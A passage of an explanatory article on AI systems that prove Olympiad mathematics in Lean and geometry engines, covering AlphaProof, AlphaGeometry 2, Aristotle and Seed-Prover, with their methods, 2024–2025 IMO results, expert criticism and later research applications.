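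Krywko reports that AlphaProof needed hundreds of TPU-days per problem, which DeepMind's team concedes is too expensive for most research groups. A three-day run totaling 500 TPU-days would need about 170 TPUs running continuously.

### AlphaGeometry 2

DeepMind had not optimised AlphaProof for geometry and used a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, for problem 4. AlphaGeometry 2 works in its own notation instead of Lean. For example, "cong a b c d" means that the segments AB and CD are equally long, and "coll a b c" means that A, B and C lie on one line. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail.

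Computers can prove geometry theorems in two main ways. Algebraic methods, such as Wu's method, turn the diagram into polynomial equations and manipulate those. The other kind, which AlphaGeometry 2 uses, works from facts about angles, lengths and circles, more as a person would.

Its core is a deduction engine, a conventional program with a fixed set of rules. The engine starts with a list of the facts in the problem, applies every rule that fits, adds the results to the list and repeats until nothing new appears. A second component combines known equations between angles or lengths. The problem is solved if the desired conclusion is on the final list.

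The engine alone can only relate points that are already in the diagram, and many proofs need additional ones. For example, the usual schoolbook proof that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C adds a point not given in the problem, the midpoint M of BC. The triangles ABM and ACM have matching sides, so their angles match as well.

AlphaGeometry 2 uses language models for this step. They learned from about 300 million theorems that the system generated without using human problems. To make each theorem, the system drew a random diagram, used the engine to deduce every fact it could, picked one and traced back which points its proof used. Points that appeared in the proof but not in the theorem's statement became examples of useful additions.

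Before proposing a point, the model receives three lists of facts: those the engine has already deduced, those it could deduce if the conclusion were true, and others that hold when the program measures the diagram. The second list lets the model work backwards from the conclusion, as a contestant might. But the engine's own deductions do not depend on what the problem asks.

A search tree organises the attempts. At each node, a model adds one or more points and the engine runs again. Several trees run in parallel with different settings. Some are deep and narrow, some are shallow and wide, and one type forces the model to try different kinds of construction equally often. When an attempt fails, the program saves any new facts about the original points in a database that all the trees can use. All the trees stop as soon as one attempt succeeds.

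This is practical because the new engine is much faster. On 25 IMO problems that the engine could not solve alone, the original AlphaGeometry's engine took an average of 1,180 seconds to finish its deductions, and the new one took 3.4 seconds.

Chervonyi and colleagues tested the system on all 45 geometry problems set at the IMO from 2000 to 2024, which they wrote as 50 formal problems. The engine alone solved 16 and the full system solved 42, slightly more than the 40.9 they give for an average gold medallist. The system needed varied suggestions from its models. On 26 problems that require points to be added to the diagram, it solved two using only the models' most likely suggestion, and nine using 32 varied suggestions without a search tree.

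Six of the eight failures were problems that the notation could not express, including those with inequalities or a variable number of points. The original AlphaGeometry could not have attempted problem 4 because its notation could not express an equation between sums of angles.

### Problem 4 and the point E

Problem 4 starts with a triangle ABC and its inscribed circle, whose centre is I. L is the midpoint of AB, and the line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. The line parallel to AB that also touches the inscribed circle meets BC at Y. K and X are defined for side AC in the same way as L and Y are for AB. The task is to prove that the angles KIL and XPY add up to 180°.

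AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI so that angle AEB is 90°. E therefore lies on the circle with diameter AB, whose centre is L. In triangle ALE, the sides LA and LE are equal because both are radii, and the angle between them equals angle B of the original triangle. Triangle IPC also has two equal sides with the same angle between them, so the two triangles are similar.

E also makes triangle ABE similar to YBI, since both have a right angle and half of angle B. The midpoint L had no obvious connection to P or Y before, but it is now related to both, and the engine can complete the proof from these and other similar triangles.

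Later work suggests that the problem did not require a trained language model, even though the construction looks inspired. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) introduces HAGeo, which chooses extra points by hand-written rules, and reports that it solved the 2024 problem within 20 seconds, about as fast as AlphaGeometry 2. HAGeo also solved 28 of 30 older IMO problems. Adding points at random solved 25, the same number as the original AlphaGeometry.

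Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined Wu's method, an algebraic technique, with conventional deduction and solved only four fewer problems than the original AlphaGeometry on the same 30. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27. AlphaGeometry 2 later solved all 30, so its language models and larger search do help, but much of the ability to solve Olympiad geometry comes from fast deduction and many attempts.

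The geometry proof also had a weaker check than the Lean proofs. In AlphaGeometry 2, the same program finds the deductions and certifies them, and no small independent kernel checks them. The HAGeo team mention that mistakes in AlphaGeometry's code may have caused errors in its proofs, and they had an IMO gold medallist check their own program's proofs by hand. The marking by Gowers and Myers was therefore a more important safeguard for problem 4 than for the other three.

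### Reactions

Gowers called it "very impressive" that the program could find a non-obvious construction, and said this was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. By contrast, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* describes AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 as very brute-force and says AI systems in general lack creativity. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from medals, because the gold threshold depends on how hard people find the problems, and AI systems find different things hard.

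Even so, problem 6 was a demanding test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* rates all five problems that language models solved in 2025 as significantly easier. The mathematician Clara Grima, commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), drew the opposite conclusion from Epoch AI's. She argued that Olympiad problems need little knowledge and a great deal of ingenuity, so AlphaProof had shown that a machine could achieve ingenuity.

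Lean users who read the proofs found them effective but strange. Floris van Doorn pointed out that the solution to problem 2 opens with a proof by induction on the number 12. Induction normally proves a statement for every whole number by showing that each case implies the next. AlphaProof instead wrote 12 as 10 + 2, put the whole substantive argument in the first case, and treated the other as trivial. Van Doorn thought a contestant who wrote this would probably still get full marks, since IMO markers tolerate irrelevant steps if the correct argument is there.

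Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days. His more serious doubt was about research. He argued that IMO problems yield to a small, well-defined list of techniques, whereas a research problem can take months or years and may need concepts that Lean's library does not contain. Gowers was more optimistic and told *The New York Times* that a useful research tool was probably not far away. Progress since then favours Gowers's view. By 2026 he was calling OpenAI's solutions to ten problems extraordinarily impressive, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

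The Lean developer Kim Morrison expected a modest version of AlphaProof to be useful much sooner. Mathematicians often think of a small statement that would help with a larger problem, without knowing whether it is true. A program that sometimes proved such statements would save them time even if nobody could follow its proofs. Buzzard at first mistakenly thought Morrison meant that the machine would come up with the intermediate statement itself, and replied that this would be a really powerful tool.

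## Aristotle, 2025: tree search guided by informal lemmas

Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, comes up with intermediate statements itself, an ability that Buzzard had said would make a really powerful tool. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold-medal score. Aristotle builds Lean proofs step by step with an explicit search, as AlphaProof does, but differs in first writing a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and breaking it into lemmas, which the search then tries to prove. The paper *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) describes this system and a separate program for geometry.

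### The search

The search starts from a Lean file with gaps marked "sorry" and tries to fill every gap with a proof. One language model both proposes the steps and estimates the value of each proof state, and a short code in the prompt selects the task. At the IMO this model had more than 200 billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as AlphaProof's network.

Before proposing a step, the model reasons in text that the program then discards. The amount of reasoning varies from goal to goal. A step can contain several tactics and comments in English. The comments stay in the proof, so the model can read them at later steps. The prompt also includes the steps that led to the current state. Lean does not need this history, but including it made the search less likely to loop.

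Early in training, Harmonic forced the model to write comments. The model later kept writing them without being forced, which Achim and colleagues take as confirmation that comments help the search. A comparison with a model trained without comments would be stronger evidence, because the model could also have kept writing comments if they did no harm.

Aristotle merges proof states that have the same goal, known facts and variable names. Suppose a goal needs five simplifications that can be done in any order. A tree with every possible order would contain 326 states, but only 32 of them are different. Merging the duplicates turns the tree into a graph, so a proof of one state counts for every route that leads to it.

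To choose a step, the program uses a variant of AlphaZero's rule. The policy's preference for a step is the fraction of samples in which that step appeared. The model's probabilities would be misleading, because Lean often allows several wordings of the same step. If the model gives a probability of 20% to each of four equivalent wordings and 20% to a different step, each wording looks only as likely as the different step, although the first step is four times as likely in total. Counting samples and merging equivalent ones recovers the four-to-one ratio.

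If a step produces several subgoals, Aristotle works on the one that looks hardest under a pessimistic estimate. As an illustration, suppose one subgoal has an estimated value of 0.6, give or take 0.1, and another has 0.7, give or take 0.4. The pessimistic estimates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the program works on the second subgoal. Its estimated value is higher, but it is more likely to be unprovable, which would rule out the step.

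Aristotle can also try to prove the negation of any single goal. If it succeeds, the search can abandon that goal and the step that produced it. For example, the case x = 0 disproves the goal from the first section, "2 + x = 5 for every x". AlphaProof tried to disprove whole statements in half of its training attempts, whereas Aristotle can switch between proof and disproof at each goal within a search.

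Disproofs also improve the value estimates. Unlike Reap, which learned only from finished proofs, Aristotle's model trains on both proved states and nearby states that the search disproved or could not prove after considerable effort. This gives it examples of failure, though some are mislabeled because some of the unproved states must be provable.

The rest of the training resembles AlphaProof's. Harmonic started from an existing language model, automatically translated a large collection of problems into Lean, and repeatedly trained the model on proofs the search had found. It left out trivial proofs. Where a problem came with a proof in prose, an automatic judge also removed Lean proofs that did not match it. Harmonic also rewrote goals from the middle of proofs as separate theorems and used them as training examples.

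### From an informal proof to lemmas

The search can solve many Olympiad problems alone. For harder ones, Aristotle puts it inside a larger loop:

1. The model writes a proof of the theorem in prose.
2. It reorganises the proof into a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof that can use the earlier ones.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean reports any errors in the translations, and the model corrects them.
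5. The search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem, using whichever lemmas it has proved.
6. If the theorem is still unproved, the program marks each lemma as proved or unproved. The model keeps the proved ones, adds new ones, and the loop returns to step 3.

The early system Draft, Sketch, and Prove also used informal proofs to guide a formal prover. In Aristotle, only the lemmas' statements need translation, because the search finds the Lean proofs.

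Mistakes in the prose therefore waste computing time but cannot make the final proof wrong. If a lemma is false, the search will not prove it and may disprove it. If the model mistranslates a lemma into some other true statement, the result may not help, but using it cannot introduce an error. Lean's error messages in step 4 catch only badly formed statements, so a well-formed mistranslation can get through. The theorem stays fixed, and Aristotle counts a problem as solved only if Lean accepts a complete proof of that theorem.

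A failed attempt can mean that the whole strategy was wrong, or that the strategy was right but the lemmas were too large for the search. The model is instructed to consider both possibilities when it revises the list. Aristotle also runs many copies of the loop in parallel, each with its own informal proof, so it does not depend on a single strategy.

### Training on the problem

Aristotle, like AlphaProof, can update its model while working on a single problem. AlphaProof trained on variants of the problem, whereas Aristotle trains on its attempts at the problem itself and at the lemmas from its informal proofs. If a round of attempts fails, Aristotle retrains the model on records of those searches and starts another round.

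A lemma belongs to a plan for proving the theorem, so practising on it is useful if the plan is roughly right, whereas an arbitrary variant may have little to do with the solution. Training also makes a technique that worked on a lemma from one informal proof more likely to be used when searching for proofs of lemmas from another.

Before the IMO, this training let the model solve difficult problems that it had previously failed on with the same search budget. It was particularly helpful with unfamiliar definitions, where Mathlib has few ready-made theorems and the model has to learn to combine basic commands. Achim and colleagues give no solve rates with and without the training, so its contribution is even harder to judge than AlphaProof's.

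### Yuclid, the geometry engine

Aristotle solves geometry problems outside Lean, using an approach based on AlphaGeometry. Its deduction engine, Yuclid, applies geometric rules and combines equations, as AlphaGeometry 2's engine does. Yuclid first measures a diagram to find which rules could apply, then tries to prove that they do. It is up to 500 times as fast as the original AlphaGeometry's engine. Given prepared diagrams for 30 older Olympiad problems, it solved 17 and ran out of rules to apply on the other 13, all in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core.

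Yuclid also works with squared lengths, which lets it use the fact that

AB ⊥ CD if and only if AC² + BD² = AD² + BC²

If B and C are the same point, this becomes Pythagoras' theorem. The squared lengths appear without products or roots, so the engine can combine such equations by the method for simultaneous linear equations. The team also tried adding the law of sines, which relates a triangle's sides to its angles. With it, the engine solved one more of the 30 problems but ran about ten times slower, so the team left it off by default.

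### The 2025 Olympiad

Aristotle solved problems 1 to 5. If each proof earned full marks, its score was 35 points, exactly that year's gold threshold. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs and revises them instead of searching step by step, also reached a gold-medal score with formal proofs.

Neither Aristotle nor the other systems with gold-medal scores solved problem 6, widely regarded as the hardest. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. It is a combinatorics problem, like the two that AlphaProof failed to solve in 2024.

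People translated the six problem statements into Lean, as they had at DeepMind in 2024, and Aristotle translated all the lemmas. For problems that asked for an unknown value, a language model with basic programming tools proposed candidates, and the prover received a formal statement that already contained one. Joseph Myers, who had helped to mark AlphaProof's solutions, questioned this in *Harmonic*, a discussion among Lean users (Meiburg, 2025). Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that the prover received only the proposed answer, without the reasoning behind it. He declined to explain how the system that proposed answers worked.

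Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* reports that nearly 500,000 CPUs ran Lean at once for part of the contest, because Lean has to check every proposed step. That figure excludes the GPUs that ran the language model, which were probably a large part of the cost. Harmonic has not published the number of GPUs, the number of parallel attempts or the time each problem took. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked about the time in the same discussion and received no answer. It is therefore impossible to say whether Aristotle would have met the contestants' time limit or was cheaper than AlphaProof.

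Harmonic's announcement of 28 July 2025, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, said that the proofs needed no human checking because software had verified them. But Lean users soon found that the proofs of problems 3 and 4 used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a calculation as an ordinary compiled program. Lean accepts the result through an additional axiom, without the kernel checking the calculation.

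The calculations were trivial. According to Meiburg, who works at Harmonic, the one in problem 3 confirmed that 8 can be divided by 2 exactly three times, and one in problem 4 confirmed that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. Kim Morrison reviewed them all and found them correct, so there is little reason to doubt the proofs. Myers still argued that a proof needing this kind of review is an informal solution, and he said the same of geometry proofs that take information from a diagram. By his standard, only problems 1 and 5 had fully formal proofs. Achim had said earlier in the discussion that Harmonic could turn the tactic off with little loss of performance.

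The proofs were also long. Justin Asher, another participant, counted 96,000 characters for problem 1 and 98,000 for problem 5, about twice the length of the longest human-written IMO proof in Mathlib's archive. Myers pointed out that human authors shorten their proofs during review and move generally useful lemmas into the library. He found Aristotle's proofs much more readable than AlphaProof's.

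### Problem 4: repairing an informal proof

In Problem 4, each term of a sequence after the first is the sum of the previous term's three largest proper divisors (divisors smaller than the number itself). Every term must have at least three proper divisors. The task is to find all starting numbers for which the sequence continues forever.

Starting from 72, the next term is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. Since 39 + 26 + 13 is also 78, the sequence stays at 78. Starting from 40, the sequence continues 38, 22, 14, 10, 8, 7 and stops, because 7 has only one proper divisor.

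One of Aristotle's informal proofs reached a case in which the next term is smaller than the current one. It concluded that the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing", and that an infinite sequence of positive integers can do this only if it eventually becomes constant. The surrounding text used the word "decreasing" for three different properties:

| Property | Condition | Possible for an infinite sequence of positive integers? |
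|---|---|---|
| Decreases at some point | aₙ₊₁ < aₙ for at least one n | Yes |
| Weakly decreasing | aₙ₊₁ ≤ aₙ for every n | Yes, but it eventually becomes constant |
| Strictly decreasing | aₙ₊₁ < aₙ for every n | No |

The informal proof contained two errors. One decrease does not imply that the sequence will keep decreasing, and a sequence that becomes constant is not strictly decreasing.

The argument's idea is still sound, but it needs another fact. If a term is not a multiple of 6, the next term is smaller and is also not a multiple of 6. The sequence then decreases at every step from that term on, which positive integers cannot do forever, so every term of an infinite sequence must be a multiple of 6.

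In Lean, the three properties are different formulas, and a proof of one does not count as a proof of another, so the prover could not copy the mistake. Achim and colleagues report that Aristotle kept the main ideas of the informal proof and filled the gaps during formalization. The comments in the finished Lean proof explain the corrected argument in English.

### Problem 3: inventing a useful set

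Problem 3 concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. It asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. The answer is 4.

Early in its work on the problem, Aristotle defined the set S of all primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1. The problem does not mention this set, but it gives a natural way to divide the functions into cases. Setting a and b both equal to a prime p shows that f(p) divides pᵖ, so f(p) is either 1 or a multiple of p. If p is in S, then f(b) and b leave the same remainder when divided by p, for every b. If S is infinite, this holds for infinitely many primes, so f(b) = b for every b.

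Several of the lemmas in the final proof use S. For problem 5, which is about a two-player game, Aristotle also introduced a function that the problem does not mention, k√2/(2k − 1). AlphaProof's search could also introduce new objects within a tactic, but Aristotle's lemma system can define one at the start and build a series of results on it.

Aristotle's solution to problem 1 was unlike most human solutions. The problem involves lines through points arranged in a triangle, and a typical solution uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but awkward to prove in Lean. Aristotle instead used an algebraic argument about permutations that leave no element in its original place.

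### From contest problems to research

Aristotle had found errors outside the IMO before its public release. Harmonic tested it on several chapters of a Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook on real analysis, and it disproved four exercises. One involved the condition

|f(x) − f(x₀) − L(x − x₀)| < ε|x − x₀|

for every x close to x₀. The condition fails when x equals x₀, because both sides are then zero and zero is not less than zero. Aristotle proved all the other exercises it received, and Tao's project has since corrected the four false ones.

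Harmonic opened Aristotle to everyone in January 2026. Sharpe (2026), an early user who described himself as not very experienced with Lean, wrote in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone* that the system filled gaps in simple proofs faster than he could, though the results were "not very nice-looking." Mathematicians also give it informal arguments to formalize. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026) describes a project that alternated between the two uses, revising the prose, updating the Lean files and then filling the remaining gaps.

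Some of these informal arguments come from other AI systems. In January 2026, Aristotle turned an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro into a Lean proof of Erdős problem 728. The problem is listed on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature.

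A similar collaboration on problem 650 repeated the pattern of the Olympiad's problem 4. The draft proof, by GPT-5.4 Pro, matched each number in a set with a pair of its multiples and relied on no two numbers having the same pair. The draft's matching rule did not guarantee this, as van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) explain in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*. They discovered the mistake only after Aristotle had finished the Lean proof, and were confused about how a faulty argument could have passed. When they translated the Lean proof back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked, and they used the new rule in their paper.

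Aristotle has also found proofs without being given an argument. One result, from November 2026, is about choosing three integers so that the sums of exactly h of them, with repeats allowed, include every integer from 0 up to as high a limit as possible. For h = 2, both {0, 1, 2} and {−1, 1, 2} give every integer from 0 to 4. Melvyn Nathanson had asked how the best sets with a negative number compare with the best sets without one.

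Aristotle proved that the two kinds do equally well for every even h except 4. A negative number lowers the limit from 10 to 8 for h = 4, and also lowers it for every odd h. *Positivity and Negativity for h-Bases for n* (van Doorn, Monticone and Nathanson, 2026) reports that Aristotle discovered and verified the first proofs autonomously. Nathanson then studied them, used Aristotle's chat interface to clarify the reasoning, and wrote new proofs that incorporate some of its methods. Pietro Monticone works at Harmonic, so this is not an independent test of Aristotle.

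Monticone also contributed to *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (van Doorn, Judin and colleagues, 2026), which presents Aristotle's solutions to eight open problems in group theory, one of them published in 1969. In a group, the result of a multiplication can depend on the order of the elements. One problem asked whether, for any n and any k from 1 to n!, some group has n elements that give exactly k different products when multiplied in all n! orders. Aristotle constructed such groups. The human team monitored the work, answered requests for clarification and wrote the paper, but did not suggest mathematical steps.

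Even when Aristotle's proof is correct, people have to check which statement it proves. *Global Product Intersection Sets in Semigroups* (2026), a paper on another set of open problems, reports that the prompt did not define "asymptotically strictly decreasing", and Aristotle used a stronger definition than the one intended. The Lean code includes a proof that both definitions lead to the same answer, so the difference did not matter in this case.

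Published successes do not show how often Aristotle fails. In 2025, Myers asked Harmonic to commit to disclosing every problem it had attempted whenever it announced a solution to an open problem. Another participant objected that nobody asks a mathematician to list unsolved problems after a talk. Myers replied that a company aiming for "mathematical superintelligence" should publish a success rate that people can compare with their own.

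*Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (Lau, 2026) describes one failure in detail. In the problem, from the 2009 IMO, a grasshopper makes n jumps to the right, each of a different length. There are n − 1 forbidden points, and the sum of all the jumps is not one of them. The task is to prove that some order of the jumps avoids every forbidden point. For jumps of 1, 2 and 3 with 1 and 3 forbidden, the only safe order is 2, 3, 1, which lands on 2, 5 and 6. Contestants averaged 0.168 points out of 7.

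Aristotle ran for about eight hours. Its plan was to take the order with the largest total of safe landing points and swap two neighbouring jumps, which changes only one landing point. If the grasshopper lands on a forbidden point, swapping the jump that took it there with the next one must put the new landing point on a forbidden point too, because otherwise the swapped order would have a larger total.

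Lean verified four lemmas for this part of the argument. Aristotle did not prove the remaining step, that the swaps produce at least n different forbidden points, which would contradict the limit of n − 1. The main theorem still ended in "sorry", so a user who checked only that the file compiled could mistake it for a finished proof. Lau's study covers a single run, so it is weak evidence of how often Aristotle would fail on problems of this difficulty.

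Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, tested Aristotle on two longer projects, the formalization of two research papers covering four Erdős problems. It failed on both after tens of hours. Their own system, LeanMarathon, completed all seven main theorems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total. It divides the work among several AI agents, one of which checks that the Lean statements match the paper before the others start proving anything. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single agent can lose many hours of work to one early mistake in a statement, because later proofs depend on it. Aristotle's internal design is not public, so they could not establish whether this was why it failed.

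## Seed-Prover, 2025: whole proofs revised against Lean

Seed-Prover, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, writes a complete proof and then revises it using Lean's error messages. AlphaProof and Aristotle instead run each proposed step through Lean before choosing the next one. At the 2025 IMO, Seed-Prover solved four problems by the deadline and received an official silver-medal score. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and Seed-Geometry, a separate program for geometry.

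The Seed-Prover paper argues that step-by-step provers often work in steps too small for high-level reasoning. A model that writes whole proofs can reason at length in ordinary language and plan the entire argument. But earlier whole-proof models typically wrote each proof without feedback from Lean, and a single error makes a proof fail. The usual remedy was to generate many independent proofs in the hope that one would pass. Seed-Prover keeps the long reasoning, but divides its proofs into lemmas and revises them using Lean's feedback.

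### Proofs built from lemmas

Seed-Prover states and proves some smaller results before it starts on the main theorem. Written in this style, the proof from the first section that "p and q" implies "q and p" could look like this:

```
lemma right_half (p q : Prop) (both : p ∧ q) : q := by
  exact both.right

lemma left_half (p q : Prop) (both : p ∧ q) : p := by
  exact both.left

theorem swap (p q : Prop) : (p ∧ q) → (q ∧ p) := by
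  intro both
  constructor
  exact right_half p q both
  exact left_half p q both
```

Lean can check each lemma separately. If the proof of `left_half` contained a mistake, the model could keep the correct proof of `right_half` and rewrite only the faulty one. The number of proved lemmas is also a rough measure of progress, which a failed proof written as a single block doesn't provide.

For difficult problems, the program keeps a lemma pool from all its attempts, recording each lemma's proof, difficulty and dependencies on other lemmas. A later attempt can combine lemmas from different failed proofs. Rute had criticised parallel searches for sharing no information. AlphaProof shares information between searches by retraining its network, while the lemma pool shares proved results without changing the network.

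### Training with a reward of 0 or 1

ByteDance trained the model by reinforcement learning on public problem collections and on problems it had formalized itself. The reward is 1 if the model proves the formal statement and 0 otherwise, with a formatting penalty to encourage it to write lemmas first. The length of the proof does not affect the reward, whereas AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic on the longest branch of its proof.

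The model learns little from a reward of this kind if every attempt at a problem gets the same result. The team therefore left out problems that the model solved more than a quarter of the time. For problems too hard to solve in one pass, a part of the system called the proposer wrote easier variants, and the model practised on those. As training went on, the team used harder problems and allowed longer answers.

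Seed-Prover was also trained to revise proofs. Earlier whole-proof models received only the formal statement during this kind of training, but Seed-Prover's prompts also included a random selection of other material, such as hints or proofs in prose, proved and failed lemmas, earlier attempts and their summaries, and Lean's error messages. It receives the same kinds of material when it works on a new problem.

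### The light budget: 8 to 16 revisions

Seed-Prover can run on a light, medium or heavy compute budget. On the light budget, the model writes a proof, receives Lean's errors, summarises what it tried and writes another version. It makes 8 to 16 separate attempts, with a limit of 8 to 16 revisions each, so it can write 64 to 256 proofs in one or two hours. The summaries help because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

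Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO shows how much revision can save. It asks for all functions f, from positive numbers to positive numbers, such that for every x exactly one y satisfies

x · f(y) + y · f(x) ≤ 2

The answer is f(x) = 1/x. The left side is then x/y + y/x, a positive number plus its reciprocal, which is at least 2 and equals 2 only when y = x. Showing that no other function works is harder. Seed-Prover proved the result on the light budget, but without revision it succeeded only when allowed up to 8,192 independent attempts.

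That is 32 to 128 times as many proofs as the light budget allows. The reduction in computing is probably smaller, because the model has to process the error messages and earlier work before each revision. The comparison also covers only one problem. Still, a large reduction is plausible, because a proof with the right idea fails in Lean if one theorem name is misspelled, and starting again discards that idea. Chen, Gu and colleagues saw the model revise in two main ways, by correcting Lean syntax and by reworking its proof sketch, sometimes changing the whole approach.

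### The medium budget: separate work on hard lemmas

Suppose a proof has six lemmas and Lean accepts four. If the model keeps revising the whole file, it may run out of attempts before it proves the other two. On the medium budget, the program gives each difficult lemma its own run of eight attempts with eight revisions each. If any of these runs succeeds, the program adds the new result to the prompt for the main proof and continues revising that proof.

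PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate contest problems in Lean, gives the best measure of what this adds. Seed-Prover solved 201 of the 657 problems on the light budget. The team used the medium budget only on the remaining 456 and solved another 130, for a total of 331. The previous record was 86. Medium runs take several hours to several days, so some of the improvement may come simply from more computing.

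### The heavy budget: 5,000 conjectures

With the medium budget, the model works on the details of a proof it has already outlined. The heavy budget is for problems where the model has no workable outline. It starts with the proposer, which suggests properties that the objects in the problem might have, without trying to solve the problem. For a problem about an unknown function, it might suggest that the function is periodic or increasing.

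Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO, in which f(a) must divide bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b, is an example. One natural conjecture is that f never takes the same value twice, which is false because the constant function f(n) = 1 satisfies the condition. Another is that f(n) always divides nⁿ, which can be proved by setting a and b both equal to n. Someone could think of either conjecture without knowing the solution to the problem.

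The proposer produces 10 to 50 conjectures at a time, and by default the conjecture pool starts with 5,000. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each one on the light budget. Proved conjectures move to the lemma pool, where they can help with later proofs, and the proposer uses them to suggest more conjectures. If every conjecture took the full light budget, Seed-Prover would write between 320,000 and 1.28 million proofs for the initial pool alone.

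After several days the pool contains thousands of proved lemmas, far too many to put in one prompt. The program scores each lemma by how often attempts to prove it succeeded, how relevant another language model judges it to be, and how long its proof is. It discards irrelevant lemmas and those with short proofs. The lemmas that Seed-Prover rarely managed to prove are often crucial to the final proof, presumably because the model could prove an easy lemma again whenever it needed one. A few hundred of the highest-scoring lemmas then go into a medium run on the original problem.

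Seed-Prover's conjectures, unlike Aristotle's lemmas, do not depend on an informal proof of the whole theorem. Chen, Gu and colleagues say that this lets the system solve problems that the model cannot solve in natural language. But it also leads the system to do a lot of work on true statements that contribute nothing to the solution.

Human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to which budget a problem needs. On a scale used by Olympiad coaches, problem 6 of 2003 is rated 35 and problem 4 of 2025 is rated 15, but the first needed only the medium budget and the second the heavy one. Some of the hardest miniF2F problems that Seed-Prover solved came from an American school contest. They are fairly easy to reason about in words but awkward in Lean because they require counting an equation's roots or relating them to its coefficients.

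### Four problems by the deadline

The IMO invited ByteDance to take part in 2025. People translated the problems into Lean. For questions that asked for a value, ByteDance's general language model Seed1.6-Thinking proposed answers beforehand. AlphaProof and Aristotle had both kinds of help too. In the discussion that Meiburg started, Joseph Myers said he believed that the IMO had been ready to supply a common Lean version, but that the AI teams wanted the problems only in English. So ByteDance and Harmonic each wrote their own formal statements, which makes their results harder to compare.

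Contestants took the two exam papers on 15 and 16 July, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025), and the AI teams had until 18 July to submit proofs. The table combines the budgets that Chen, Gu and colleagues report with the times and scores in ByteDance Seed's announcement (2025).

| Problem | Subject | Method | Time | Lean proof | Official points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
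| 1 | Combinatorics | Heavy | Four more days after the contest | 4,000 lines | 2 |
| 2 | Geometry | Seed-Geometry | 2 seconds | None | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | Heavy | 3 days | 2,000 lines | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | Heavy | 3 days | 4,000 lines | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics and algebra | Medium | 1 day | Length not given | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | | | 0 |

Seed-Prover officially scored 30 points, a silver medal. Its four complete solutions earned 28, exactly the silver threshold, so it would have won silver without the two points it received for problem 1. Such partial credit is unusual for a Lean prover.

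Problem 1 is to find how many of the lines covering a triangular arrangement of points can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any of three given directions. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. The ByteDance Seed team explain in a fuller version of the announcement that by the deadline the system had found the correct construction but had not yet proved that no other number is possible.

The later proof of problem 1 would have brought the score to 35, the gold threshold. *Aristotle* counts this late proof when it describes Seed-Prover as a gold-medal system, but the IMO did not count it, as ByteDance Seed says in its code repository, *Seed-Prover* (2025). Chen, Gu and colleagues mention searches for problems 1, 3, 4 and 5, but none for problem 6. The system may never have had a correct answer to problem 6 to try to prove.

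Different problems were hard for Seed-Prover and for the contestants. Five of the six members of the British team solved problem 1 completely, and the sixth lost one point. Only three of the six solved problem 3. Seed-Prover finished problem 3 by the deadline but needed about a week for problem 1, whose usual proof is awkward to write in Lean. It had far more time than the contestants, and within their time limit it might have completely solved only problem 2.

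In a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader at the IMO called AI companies' claims of "officially graded" solutions "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual graders is different from official marking. The post appeared the day before ByteDance's announcement and responded to other companies. ByteDance has a better claim to official grading than most, since by its account the IMO helped organise the scoring and confirmed the result before publication.

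The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, their computing or the extent of human involvement, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. ByteDance published the Lean proofs of problems 1, 3, 4 and 5, so anyone can check them, but readers have to trust its account of the running times and the human role. ByteDance has not said how many processors it used.

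Seed-Prover's proofs are long even by the standards of formal mathematics. In the same discussion among Lean users, Justin Asher noted that AlphaProof's solution to problem 1 of the 2024 IMO took only 6,400 characters, a fifteenth of the length of Aristotle's solution to problem 1 of 2025, and that ByteDance's proofs were also very long. The comparison is loose because the problems are different. AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic may also explain some of the difference, since Seed-Prover's reward doesn't favor short proofs. Seed-Prover soon became faster. In December, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported that a new version had proved the same five problems within 16.5 hours.

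### Past Olympiads and other tests

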